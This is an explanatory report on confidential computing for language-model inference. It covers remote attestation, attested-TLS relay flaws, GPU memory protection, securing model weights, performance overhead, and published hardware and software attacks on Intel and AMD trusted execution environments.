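*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the participants names that do not depend on any one maker's chips. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in 2023 as an informational document, not a standard. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and produces an attestation result, which the relying party uses to decide whether to go ahead. In the hospital's case, the virtual machine is the attester and the hospital is a relying party. The verifier may be the hospital's own software or a service that someone else runs.

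The architecture describes two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which has a verifier examine it.

Cohere, a language model developer, uses both in a service called Model Vault Encrypted. The customer installs a proxy, a program that relays all the customer's requests to the model. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that on AMD servers the service follows the background-check model. The proxy sends a nonce and receives the raw evidence. It acts as the verifier on the customer's own machine, checking the CPU's part of the evidence itself and relying on Nvidia's attestation service for the GPU's part. On Intel servers, the service follows the passport model. The virtual machine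 sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and receives a signed token valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature on the token.

The two routes differ in whom the hospital relies on and how fresh the evidence is. An AMD server produces evidence in response to the hospital's own nonce. An Intel server responds to a nonce from Intel instead, and the hospital accepts a result that may be some minutes old. A hospital that uses an Intel server already relies on Intel for the chip, so the passport route doesn't require it to trust another company, but it does require it to trust an online service that someone could compromise. Intel offers attestation reports for its own servers to prove that the service was running unmodified code when it issued a given token.

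On both routes, a program that Cohere supplies controls whether data is sent. The program runs where the hospital can inspect it, but a hospital that installs it without inspecting it is trusting Cohere to have implemented the check correctly. Cohere's web app also shows a verification badge for each deployment, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes the badge as only informational. The proxy's check is what stops the data from leaving.

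### Where reference values come from

Suppose the cloud company writes serving software that copies every note to another server, and publishes that software's launch measurement as the approved value. The hospital's check would pass every day, because the chip is genuine, the signature is valid and the hash matches. The matching hash shows that the server runs the program the cloud company measured, but the hospital still doesn't know what that program does.

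A matching hash of unpublished code shows an outsider only that the program hasn't changed since an earlier check, unless an auditor has read the code in private and signed its hash. In that case, the match also shows that the auditor's findings apply to the running program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind for agencies that score research proposals with a language model. The agency hides its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, and an independent auditor uses attestation to confirm that the declared model and rules processed a given proposal.

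The chip measures compiled machine code, not source code, so publishing the source is not enough to show what is running. A reproducible build connects the two because it gives the same output, byte for byte, whoever compiles the source. Some builds are not reproducible because the compiler arranges its output differently from run to run, the program includes the time of compilation, or the build fetches the latest version of a library, which can change. When the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the published source and use a tool such as sev-snp-measure to calculate the launch measurement from the firmware, the kernel and its settings, the starting file system and the number of virtual processors. If the result equals the reference value, the running program corresponds to the published source.

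Few hospitals will ever rebuild the software to check its reference value, but they don't need to as long as somebody competent does and every customer uses the same value. But a provider might give one customer a special version with its own reference value, and no one who rebuilt the ordinary version would notice. A transparency log is meant to expose this. It is a public record that people can add entries to, but nobody can secretly remove them. If the hospital's software accepts only reference values that appear in the log, the provider has to put the special version where researchers and competitors can see it.

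Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. Each entry is hashed, each pair of neighbouring hashes is combined into a new one by H(left || right), and this repeats until a single root hash remains. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the log's operator supplies about 20 hashes from the tree, which anyone can combine with the entry's own hash to recalculate the root. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the root. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so customers and independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive. Logs also don't stop anyone from publishing a bad version, but they make it likely that people who check the log will notice.

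Cohere says its code is open and builds reproducibly. It publishes its attestation policies, which contain the expected measurements, as signed releases. On AMD servers, the proxy installs a release only after checking that its signature ties it to the official release process and to the public log Rekor. On Intel servers, Cohere registers the policy with Intel. Each token then contains the name and hash of the policy Intel applied, so a customer can check them against the published policy.

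AMD's scheme for signing expected measurements in advance also lets a verifier accept any software that a listed key holder has approved, so relying parties don't have to track each new measurement. This makes updates easier, but the hospital goes back to trusting the key holder's judgement instead of code that others can examine. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* advises that deployments with regulated data may still need source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds.

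The weights have no equivalent of readable source code, so the best reference value the hospital can get is the hash that the auditor printed after testing the model in March.

### Tying the report to an encrypted connection

The steps so far show the hospital that a virtual machine with the approved software exists somewhere, but not that the hospital's connection ends inside it. The cloud company could receive the connection on an ordinary server, forward the nonce to a genuine confidential virtual machine, return the genuine report and read the notes as they arrive.

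The usual remedy is for the virtual machine to generate a pair of encryption keys in its protected memory and put a hash of the public key in the signed 64 bytes, along with the nonce. The hospital checks that the hash matches the public key before encrypting data with it. Only a holder of the private key can then read what the hospital sends. Cohere's proxy encrypts each request to such a key, so the machines that route the request handle only encrypted data. However, the chip signs the 64 bytes without interpreting them, so the report is no evidence that the virtual machine generated its keys securely or that nobody else has a copy of the private key.

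Most encrypted traffic on the web uses a protocol called TLS. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the hospital's computer sends a value gˣ and the server sends gʸ, where x and y are secret numbers. Both sides can then calculate gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper cannot, and they derive their encryption keys from it. Normally the server also presents a certificate that ties it to a name, such as the cloud company's web address. "Attested TLS" is the general term for protocols that combine TLS with remote attestation.

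*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) applies formal analysis to protocols of this type, modelling each one mathematically to determine whether an attacker who controls the network could defeat its goals. In two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a design proposed at the IETF, the server sends its attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate. The client therefore checks what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, and the check will pass.

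Diversion can be harmful even though the other machine also runs the approved software in protected memory, because the attestation doesn't show who owns that machine or where it is. If an attacker has broken the protections of a single machine anywhere, connections meant for well-guarded servers can end up there. The hospital might have chosen its cloud company partly for its locked and guarded data centres, and it would lose that benefit, without any sign of failure, if its connection were diverted.

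*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches protocol models for attacks, to test seven ways of linking the evidence to the connection during the handshake, including the client's nonce, the server's public key and combinations of these. None of the seven tied the evidence to the keys that encrypt the application's data, so a client could accept evidence from one machine while connected to another, which is called a relay attack. According to the public vulnerability record for one affected product, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the attack depends on a temporary TLS key that the attacker has extracted from the server. The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

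That product was Cocos AI, a platform where several parties can compute together on their private data. The company's account, *TLS and TEEs*, also names Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. The consortium's project archived its code in July 2026, and the engineers behind the IETF design withdrew that design a day later. Another vendor, Privasys, moved to a different method in early September. In the September 2026 version of their draft, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

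They also argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the flaw has a higher severity score than well-known attacks on the hardware. This comparison seems weak, since two of the hardware attacks they list have no score and a score doesn't measure how often attackers succeed. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, another confidential computing vendor, accepts the findings but objects to headlines that called confidential computing's core mechanism broken. Anjuna argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol and left the hardware and remote attestation itself intact. That describes the flaw fairly, but the distinction does little to help customers whose service used such a protocol.

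The researchers' preferred remedy is to attest after the handshake. In *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), the two sides first set up an ordinary TLS connection, in which the server can prove its identity with a normal certificate. The server then sends its evidence through the connection, in a message it authenticates with a value derived from the connection's secret keys. A machine outside the connection doesn't have that value. Usama and Tiru (2026) list the unchanged TLS handshake as an advantage. The design was still a draft in July 2026.

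*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) takes another approach, for services whose owners don't want to change their applications. Its system, TLSLatch, puts into the report the hash

b = H(role, group, gʸ),

where the role marks the sender as the server and the group is the mathematical setting in which both sides calculate. The client computes b from its own connection and compares the two. TLSLatch attests a value gʸ only if it belongs to a live connection on that machine. Sardar and colleagues hold that preventing relay attacks requires a secret that both ends share. Since gʸ is public, they would presumably not accept this link as sufficient against an attacker who had extracted the server's secret y.

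Neither method identifies the machine's owner unless the client also checks an ordinary certificate. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate for its chip's unique identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, which took about 5 milliseconds in tests of a prototype. A machine outside the cloud company's data centres would have no such certificate. The hospital would have to trust the cloud company about which machines the company guards, although the hospital uses attestation to avoid relying on the company's word about software. Asad and colleagues accept the same division in SEV-SNP, whose users trust the cloud company not to tamper physically with the chips but don't trust its system software.

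### What a report leaves out

An attestation report describes what the machine loaded, mostly at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the serving software, the launch measurement stays the same. Providers differ in how often they repeat the check. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single event at start-up, after which it adds no delay to requests. Cohere checks before each session and attaches an attestation certificate to every answer. It says the result reflects the environment's current state. A new report does show that the virtual machine still exists and started from the approved software, and which firmware version is currently in use, but it would look the same if someone had taken over that software while it was running.

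A matching measurement also doesn't mean that the code is correct. The approved software may contain a mistake that sends one patient's letter to another, and everyone who rebuilds it from source will still get the same hash. Publishing the code lets people look for such mistakes, which attestation doesn't detect. The operator can also switch the machine off or refuse to deliver its reports. The hospital would notice, but it wouldn't get its letters.

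The same limit applies to the weights, because a model that leaves out drug allergies will still leave them out in a fully attested environment. Bicakci makes this point about grant proposals, where attestation can show that the declared model and rules produced a score, but judging whether the score is fair requires bias analyses, audits of the model and human reviewers.

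## Keeping prompts and weights secret on CPUs and GPUs

Once the hospital's software has accepted the attestation report, it sends a doctor's note to the server. A language model can't yet work on encrypted text at a useful speed, so the server has to decrypt both the note and the weights. Confidential computing confines the readable versions, called plaintext, to the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's protected memory. Data moving between the two is encrypted.

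### The path of a note and a set of weights

The note leaves the hospital encrypted, but services differ in where they decrypt it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, describes two arrangements. If an ordinary server at the provider decrypts the note and passes it to the TEE, the provider can read it even if the TEE works perfectly. With end-to-end encryption, only software inside the TEE can decrypt the note.

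The serving software decrypts the note inside the virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's private memory with a temporary key unique to that virtual machine. All the software inside it, usually including a whole operating system, can read the note.

The weights are stored encrypted in the cloud. After attestation, the developer's key server releases the weights' key to the virtual machine, which decrypts them. Until then, that key is itself encrypted with a master key that never leaves the key server.

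The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. Nvidia's driver, which runs in the virtual machine, therefore encrypts the note and the weights again and puts them in a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the operator can also read. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. The encryption also gives each message a tag that reveals any alteration (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a message that an attacker records and sends again fails the check.

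The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret when the virtual machine starts, and derive their keys from it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM and Ohio State University, lists 44 such keys for an H100, with separate keys for different directions and kinds of traffic. The keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

| Place | State of the note and weights | Who holds the key |
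|---|---|---|
| Network (note) | Encrypted | The hospital and the virtual machine |
| Cloud storage (weights) | Encrypted | The developer's key server, until it releases the key |
| Virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted in the memory chips, plaintext to the processor and the machine's own software | The processor |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted | The virtual machine and the GPU |
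| GPU's protected memory | Plaintext | No key: a firewall blocks access from outside |

Yin and Wang (2026) point out in *The Serialized Bridge* that a firewall protects the memory in the last row, without encryption, so the GPU's own calculations hardly slow down. Someone who opened the chip's package and probed the memory inside could in principle read the weights. Nvidia doesn't claim to stop such attacks, and Gu and colleagues consider them difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

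While writing a letter, the model also stores intermediate results from the note, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source prototype of a confidential inference service, cites research showing that an attacker can reconstruct a prompt from this cache. A server that deleted the note but kept the cache would therefore still hold the patient's data. The prototype wipes both before the answer leaves the machine.

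### What an outside study of the H100 could inspect

Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its driver, but not of the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. Gu and colleagues modified the open part of the driver to record its exchanges with an H100, and intercepted calls that the closed part made to an encryption library. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could.

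The researchers tested the firewall by trying to read all 4,194,304 positions in the address range through which the host controls the GPU. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned data. With it on, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. Nvidia has not documented what most of these positions contain, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1,042 that stayed readable matter.

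Gu and colleagues found several leaks in the traffic between driver and GPU. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the headers and queue positions readable. An operator could use these to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to make it skip, repeat or reorder commands. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. The signals the GPU sends the driver when it has finished erasing memory were also unprotected. The researchers did not recover any prompts or weights, and they reported their findings to Nvidia.

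The researchers could learn least about the transfers of prompts and weights, which matter most to the hospital. These go through CUDA, whose closed-source driver handles them without using the code the researchers could read. They saw the driver collect the expected keys and call encryption functions, but they could only infer the rest, so they rated the security of this path as unknown. They also could not see inside the GPU, and Nvidia has named one security processor as carrying out attestation in a company talk and a different one in its patents.

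Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, copied 8.25 GiB of data out of a newer GPU and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption function. The driver evidently encrypts bulk data, at least in that direction, but they did not examine whether it does so without mistakes.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and has 80 GB of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 GB, so it has to be split across at least two GPUs. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

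Hopper's original confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not the traffic between GPUs over NVLink, which Nvidia left unencrypted to improve performance. No other customer shares the NVLink connections while this mode is on, but someone who could tap them inside the server might be able to read or alter what the GPUs send each other.

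Blackwell, the next generation, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The feature became available after the chips, and a customer later confirmed in the same thread that it worked on eight B200s. Blackwell also lets several customers share a server. Yin and Wang tested a B300 server that could be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They ran two confidential virtual machines at the same time with two GPUs each, and each machine could detect only its own pair.

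Sharing adds a dependency on Fabric Manager, an operator-controlled program that sets where the switches send NVLink traffic. Yin and Wang note that customers can't verify this program or its routing tables through attestation. Encryption should limit what misdirected traffic reveals, but the hospital would have to trust the routing.

GPU memory has grown but is still unencrypted. A B200 offers about 183 GB, so the 70-billion-parameter model now fits on one GPU and doesn't need NVLink. A newer standard, TDISP, would let an attested GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link, and Nvidia designed Blackwell to support it. But in early 2026, according to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's driver still sent everything through bounce buffers on both generations. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs for the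 company's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72.

### Keeping the weights from everyone

A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, and the developer can't take it back, while a thief who reads one of the hospital's notes learns about only one patient. The developer may have to guard against its own staff as well as the cloud company and its customers. Weights are easier to protect in one respect, because they never need to leave the protected machine, whereas prompts have to enter it and answers have to leave.

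Most of the difficulty is in protecting the key that decrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key server. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. A server run by the developer avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and check attestation documents correctly, which is easy to get wrong. Running the key server inside the TEE keeps the key there from the moment it is created. A RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this third option for models dangerous enough to attract state-sponsored thieves.

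The program that decrypts the weights handles the secrets of two parties who may not trust each other, so it isn't safe for either to control it alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to inspect the source code and confirm that the running program matches it. The program can't contain any of the developer's secrets, since anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it.

None of this protects copies of the model stored elsewhere. Developers normally train a model outside a TEE, so their own storage holds a plaintext version before they encrypt it for deployment. If a backup of that version were insecure, an attacker could steal the weights from it without breaking into the protected server.

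### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) sketches a system for chips that don't all support confidential computing. Serving software is hard to review because it is large and changes often. Anthropic proposes keeping nearly all of it away from plaintext and trusting only a small program called the loader.

The loader runs in its own virtual machine. It decrypts incoming data, passes it to the AI chip, and encrypts the results before returning them. It looks like an ordinary AI chip to the rest of the inference server, so engineers can change the server without changing the loader. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server, which requires several engineers to review the code first. Otherwise, an intruder could use the loader to send out the weights.

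A TPM measures the loader's start-up. The key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements show that the loader started the reviewed code with debugging off. The weights are in plaintext only on the loader and the chip behind it. Prompts are also in plaintext on a separate server that receives requests and turns text into tokens. Anthropic says this server's security is equally important but does not describe it.

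For now, Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure their data centres and hypervisors. Encrypted memory would protect the loader from a malicious hypervisor and some physical attacks, but Anthropic found that the features for sharing such memory with an AI chip were not yet well established. The loader therefore protects mainly against intruders in Anthropic's own systems and employees acting alone, and would not meet the needs of a hospital that distrusts the cloud provider.

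Customers would also have to trust Anthropic, which signs the programs and runs the key server. Anthropic was considering independent key servers whose owners would check the code themselves, and it urged chip designers to build a root of trust into their AI chips. It called the work early research and did not promise to offer it as a product. *OpenPcc* points out that Anthropic has published neither the source code nor the compiled programs, so outsiders can't check an implementation.

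### Leasing a model that the borrower cannot copy

The 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security dealt with a harder case for keeping weights secret, in which the customer owns the machine. A "custodian" has a valuable model that a "borrower" wants to run on its own computers. Normally the custodian would have to hand over the file, and the borrower could copy it without the custodian finding out.

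In the demonstration, the model ran on an Intel CPU inside an enclave, a TEE that protects a single program. The borrower could use the model but couldn't read its weights. The enclave also gave the custodian a trustworthy record of how much computing the borrower did, and it contained an off switch that the borrower couldn't remove. The two organisations suggested that the United States could lease advanced models to allies this way, protecting the model from the ally and the ally's data from the United States.

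The mechanism that provides secrecy also protects the metering and the off switch. Both are part of the measured program, so a borrower who deleted them would change the measurement and lose access to the key. But the borrower controls the network and could block a message telling the model to stop. A reliable off switch would therefore have to stop the program unless the custodian keeps renewing the program's permission to run. The borrower can also open the machine at leisure, so physical attacks are a bigger worry than in a guarded data centre. The two organisations acknowledged that certain hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

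Their other reservation was about speed, where the most has changed. *OpenPcc* ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on an H100 with an Intel confidential virtual machine. Its own protections added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's processing time for each request. Later tests on Blackwell used models with 229 and 397 billion parameters. The tests did not include metering or an off switch, but both would add little computation, so leasing a large model now seems feasible as far as speed is concerned.

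### The cost in speed

Engineers usually report the slowdown as lost throughput, the drop in the total number of tokens per second a server produces for all its users. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured it at ETH Zurich on Intel CPUs and on the H100. The Blackwell figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, Yin and Wang work for Phala, which develops software for confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia makes the chips.

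| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel Xeon CPU with TDX | Llama 2 7B; 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B; various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B); 1,024 in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | The same | 1.5% |
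| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B; 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B; 1,024 in, 256 out, up to 32 at once | Under 1% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B; about 1,000 in and 1,000 out, 128 at once | 26% |
| Nvidia (vendor's figures) | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B; 1,024 in and out, 4 to 256 at once | 2.0–7.5% |
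| Nvidia (vendor's figures) | B300 server | The same model; 8,192 in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |

CPUs alone are practical only for small models. On two CPUs, Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 12% to 24%, and a 70-billion-parameter model took longer than 200 milliseconds per token, their threshold for keeping up with a human reader. In its summary, Nvidia says that protected performance reaches "up to 98%" of normal, which is true of the best results, but the range goes down to 92.5%. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, so their figures are better evidence of large effects than of small ones. Training has a higher overhead than well-tuned inference. Asad and Grunseid measured 10% to 13% on eight B200s with models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters.

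### Why small pieces of work cost the most

The GPU still does arithmetic at almost its normal speed. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed on the B300. Nearly all the delay comes from passing data or commands between the virtual machine and the GPU, or between GPUs.

Each crossing has a fixed cost, however little it carries. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 9.64 GB per second for transfers of 64 megabytes but only 0.13 GB per second for transfers of 4 kilobytes. Commands suffer too. Submitting one piece of work to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. A model generates one token per request in each step, and a step can require many commands, so

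added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

For Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at once, a step needed about 185 commands, so the predicted delay was 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. With more requests in each step, the GPU does more work per command, so the fixed delay becomes a smaller share of the total time. Engineers can also record a whole step's commands and submit them as one. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

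Confidential mode also prevents a server from copying finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next ones, as it normally would. The program has to wait for each copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle and caused the 34–39% loss in the table. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the loss. Yin and Wang stopped trying to overlap the two tasks, and throughput on their B300 rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection.

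The two studies disagree about the main cause of the slowdown. Yin and Wang trace almost all of it in one test to 1,138 small copies, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. They rule out the overhead of submitting commands, which Asad and Grunseid consider decisive. The studies used different chips and software versions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both broadly advise operators to make fewer, larger transfers across the boundary.

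Models that span several GPUs are also slowed by NVLink encryption, which reduces bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, before the first word of the answer, so the relative loss of speed is smaller for long answers. For MiniMax-M2.7 with a 1,024-token prompt, the loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 10.1% for 512 and 1.1% for 2,048. A discharge letter of about 500 tokens would be near the high end of this range. The hospital, with a few hundred letters a day, would hardly notice, but a cloud company running at full capacity would need about 11% more GPUs to make up a 10% loss.

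### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted data. The hospital would send an encrypted note and receive an encrypted letter, and the server would never hold the plaintext or the key. For secrecy alone, this is a stronger guarantee than any TEE can give, because the hospital would not have to trust a chip maker, a firewall or a closed driver.

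Calculating with homomorphic encryption is slow. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead at up to 10,000 times, and *OpenPcc* reports that THOR, a recent system that runs such calculations on GPUs, generates about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-token letter would take about 42 minutes, and one day's 300 letters would take more than eight days. In Asad and Grunseid's main test, eight B200s in confidential mode produced about 2,500 tokens per second with a 229-billion-parameter model. Homomorphic encryption alone also doesn't show that the server performed the right calculation, so the hospital would still need other evidence of which model wrote its letters.

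## Attacks on trusted hardware and the defences against them

Because homomorphic encryption is too slow, the hospital has to rely on a signing key inside a processor and on the processor to keep its memory private. Between autumn 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least eight attacks that defeated one or both of these protections. Three require a small device inside the server, and the other five require only software run by someone who already controls the server, such as a cloud company.

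### Attacks with a device in the server

The three physical attacks all use an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, so an interposer handles only ciphertext. But server chips encrypt memory more weakly than Intel's earlier enclaves did on PCs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to an effort to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

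On a server, the ciphertext c depends only on a key k, the memory address a and the content m:

c = E(k, a, m).

If a program writes the same content to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Suppose the hospital's software writes each patient's allergy flag, yes or no, to the same memory block, which holds nothing else. An observer who couldn't decrypt the block would see only two different ciphertexts there, and learning the true answer for one patient would reveal it for all the others. The PC design also mixed in a value that changed with every write, so repeated content looked different each time. Server chips lack this protection. They also lack freshness, which means the processor can't detect whether the ciphertext it reads back is the latest version or an old copy.

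Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, uses a device that costs less than $50 to build (Keysight, 2025). The device makes two memory addresses point to the same location, so an attacker can put old or foreign ciphertext where the processor expects its own data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on all systems with DDR4, an older kind of server memory. The researchers could read and change anything in an SGX enclave's memory and falsify the attestation of a virtual machine on AMD. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues note in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that both chipmakers exclude active devices on the memory bus from the attacks their chips are meant to stop.

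TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. It uses a device that only records memory traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). When a program signs something, it uses its secret key to choose entries from a table in memory, and an attacker who recognises the ciphertexts of those entries can work out the key.

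The result of the attack depends on where the chip keeps its signing key. Intel's design uses an enclave in main memory to handle the key that signs attestation reports, so the device could observe it. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they chose. AMD keeps its equivalent key in the separate security processor, so on AMD machines the researchers instead extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's newest server chips, stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop a device attached to the memory itself.

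Neither AMD nor Intel has repaired the weakness that memory bus interposition exploits. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel indicated to the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update.

The third physical attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. It exploits the lack of freshness by making the memory discard a write without notifying the processor, so the processor later reads the old content as if it were new. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues note in *DDRop* (2026) that earlier devices for attacking DDR5 memory were easier to notice because they were bulky and had to slow the memory down. Their device is compact and runs at full speed. According to The Hacker News' *New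 DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the device costs under $200, and the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers read a virtual machine's private memory and switched a victim machine into debug mode. They copied its contents, then restored the original data so the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also overwrote a launch measurement, which would let a machine running unapproved software present the measurement of an approved one. They demonstrated the memory reading and the switch to debug mode only with TDX's default memory protection, not its optional mode. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's chips. Intel and AMD accepted the findings but placed the attack outside their threat models. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing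 defenses* reports that no simple software patch is possible.

### Attacks with software alone

AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against an operator who controls the hypervisor. All five software attacks discussed here defeat part of this protection, and none needs special equipment.

StackWarp, a hardware flaw reported in January 2026, affects AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth. It lets a hypervisor use an undocumented control setting to shift the pointer that a protected program uses to track its temporary data. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers ran their own code inside a confidential virtual machine and recovered a private key from one faulty signature. AMD had already released updates in July and October 2025. One researcher advised operators to consider turning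 off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, on machines that handle especially sensitive work.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on the connections between the parts of an AMD processor. A malicious host could misdirect memory traffic during start-up, which let it read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD traced the flaw to a missing check in the security processor's firmware. AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the repaired versions and the version values that should appear in attestation reports. A hospital can therefore set its checking software to reject machines without the repair.

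That check relies on the way AMD ties signing keys to firmware versions, which failed on one generation of chips in May 2026. Each chip contains a root secret. In simplified form, call it s₂₅₅ and let

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ),

where H is a hash function. Firmware with version number v receives only a value derived from sᵥ and makes its signing key from that. Version 20 is 235 hashes away from the root secret, and version 21 is 234 hashes away. Someone who steals the value for version 20 would have to reverse the hash to get the one for version 21, which is infeasible. The root secret, however, gives the value for every version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

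Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They needed control of the host and its firmware storage, which an operator can have without opening the machine. They first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts old firmware. AMD had mentioned this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They could then recover the root secret because AMD had protected the fuses that store it against reading but not properly against writing.

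An attacker who has the root secret can run vulnerable firmware and sign reports that list it as the newest version. AMD acknowledged the decryption flaw, asked the researchers to keep it confidential until 12 May 2026, and issued a security brief. Shen and Qin reported the problem with the fuses separately in April. A later update can't secure a root secret that someone has already copied, so a cautious verifier might refuse all Milan chips.

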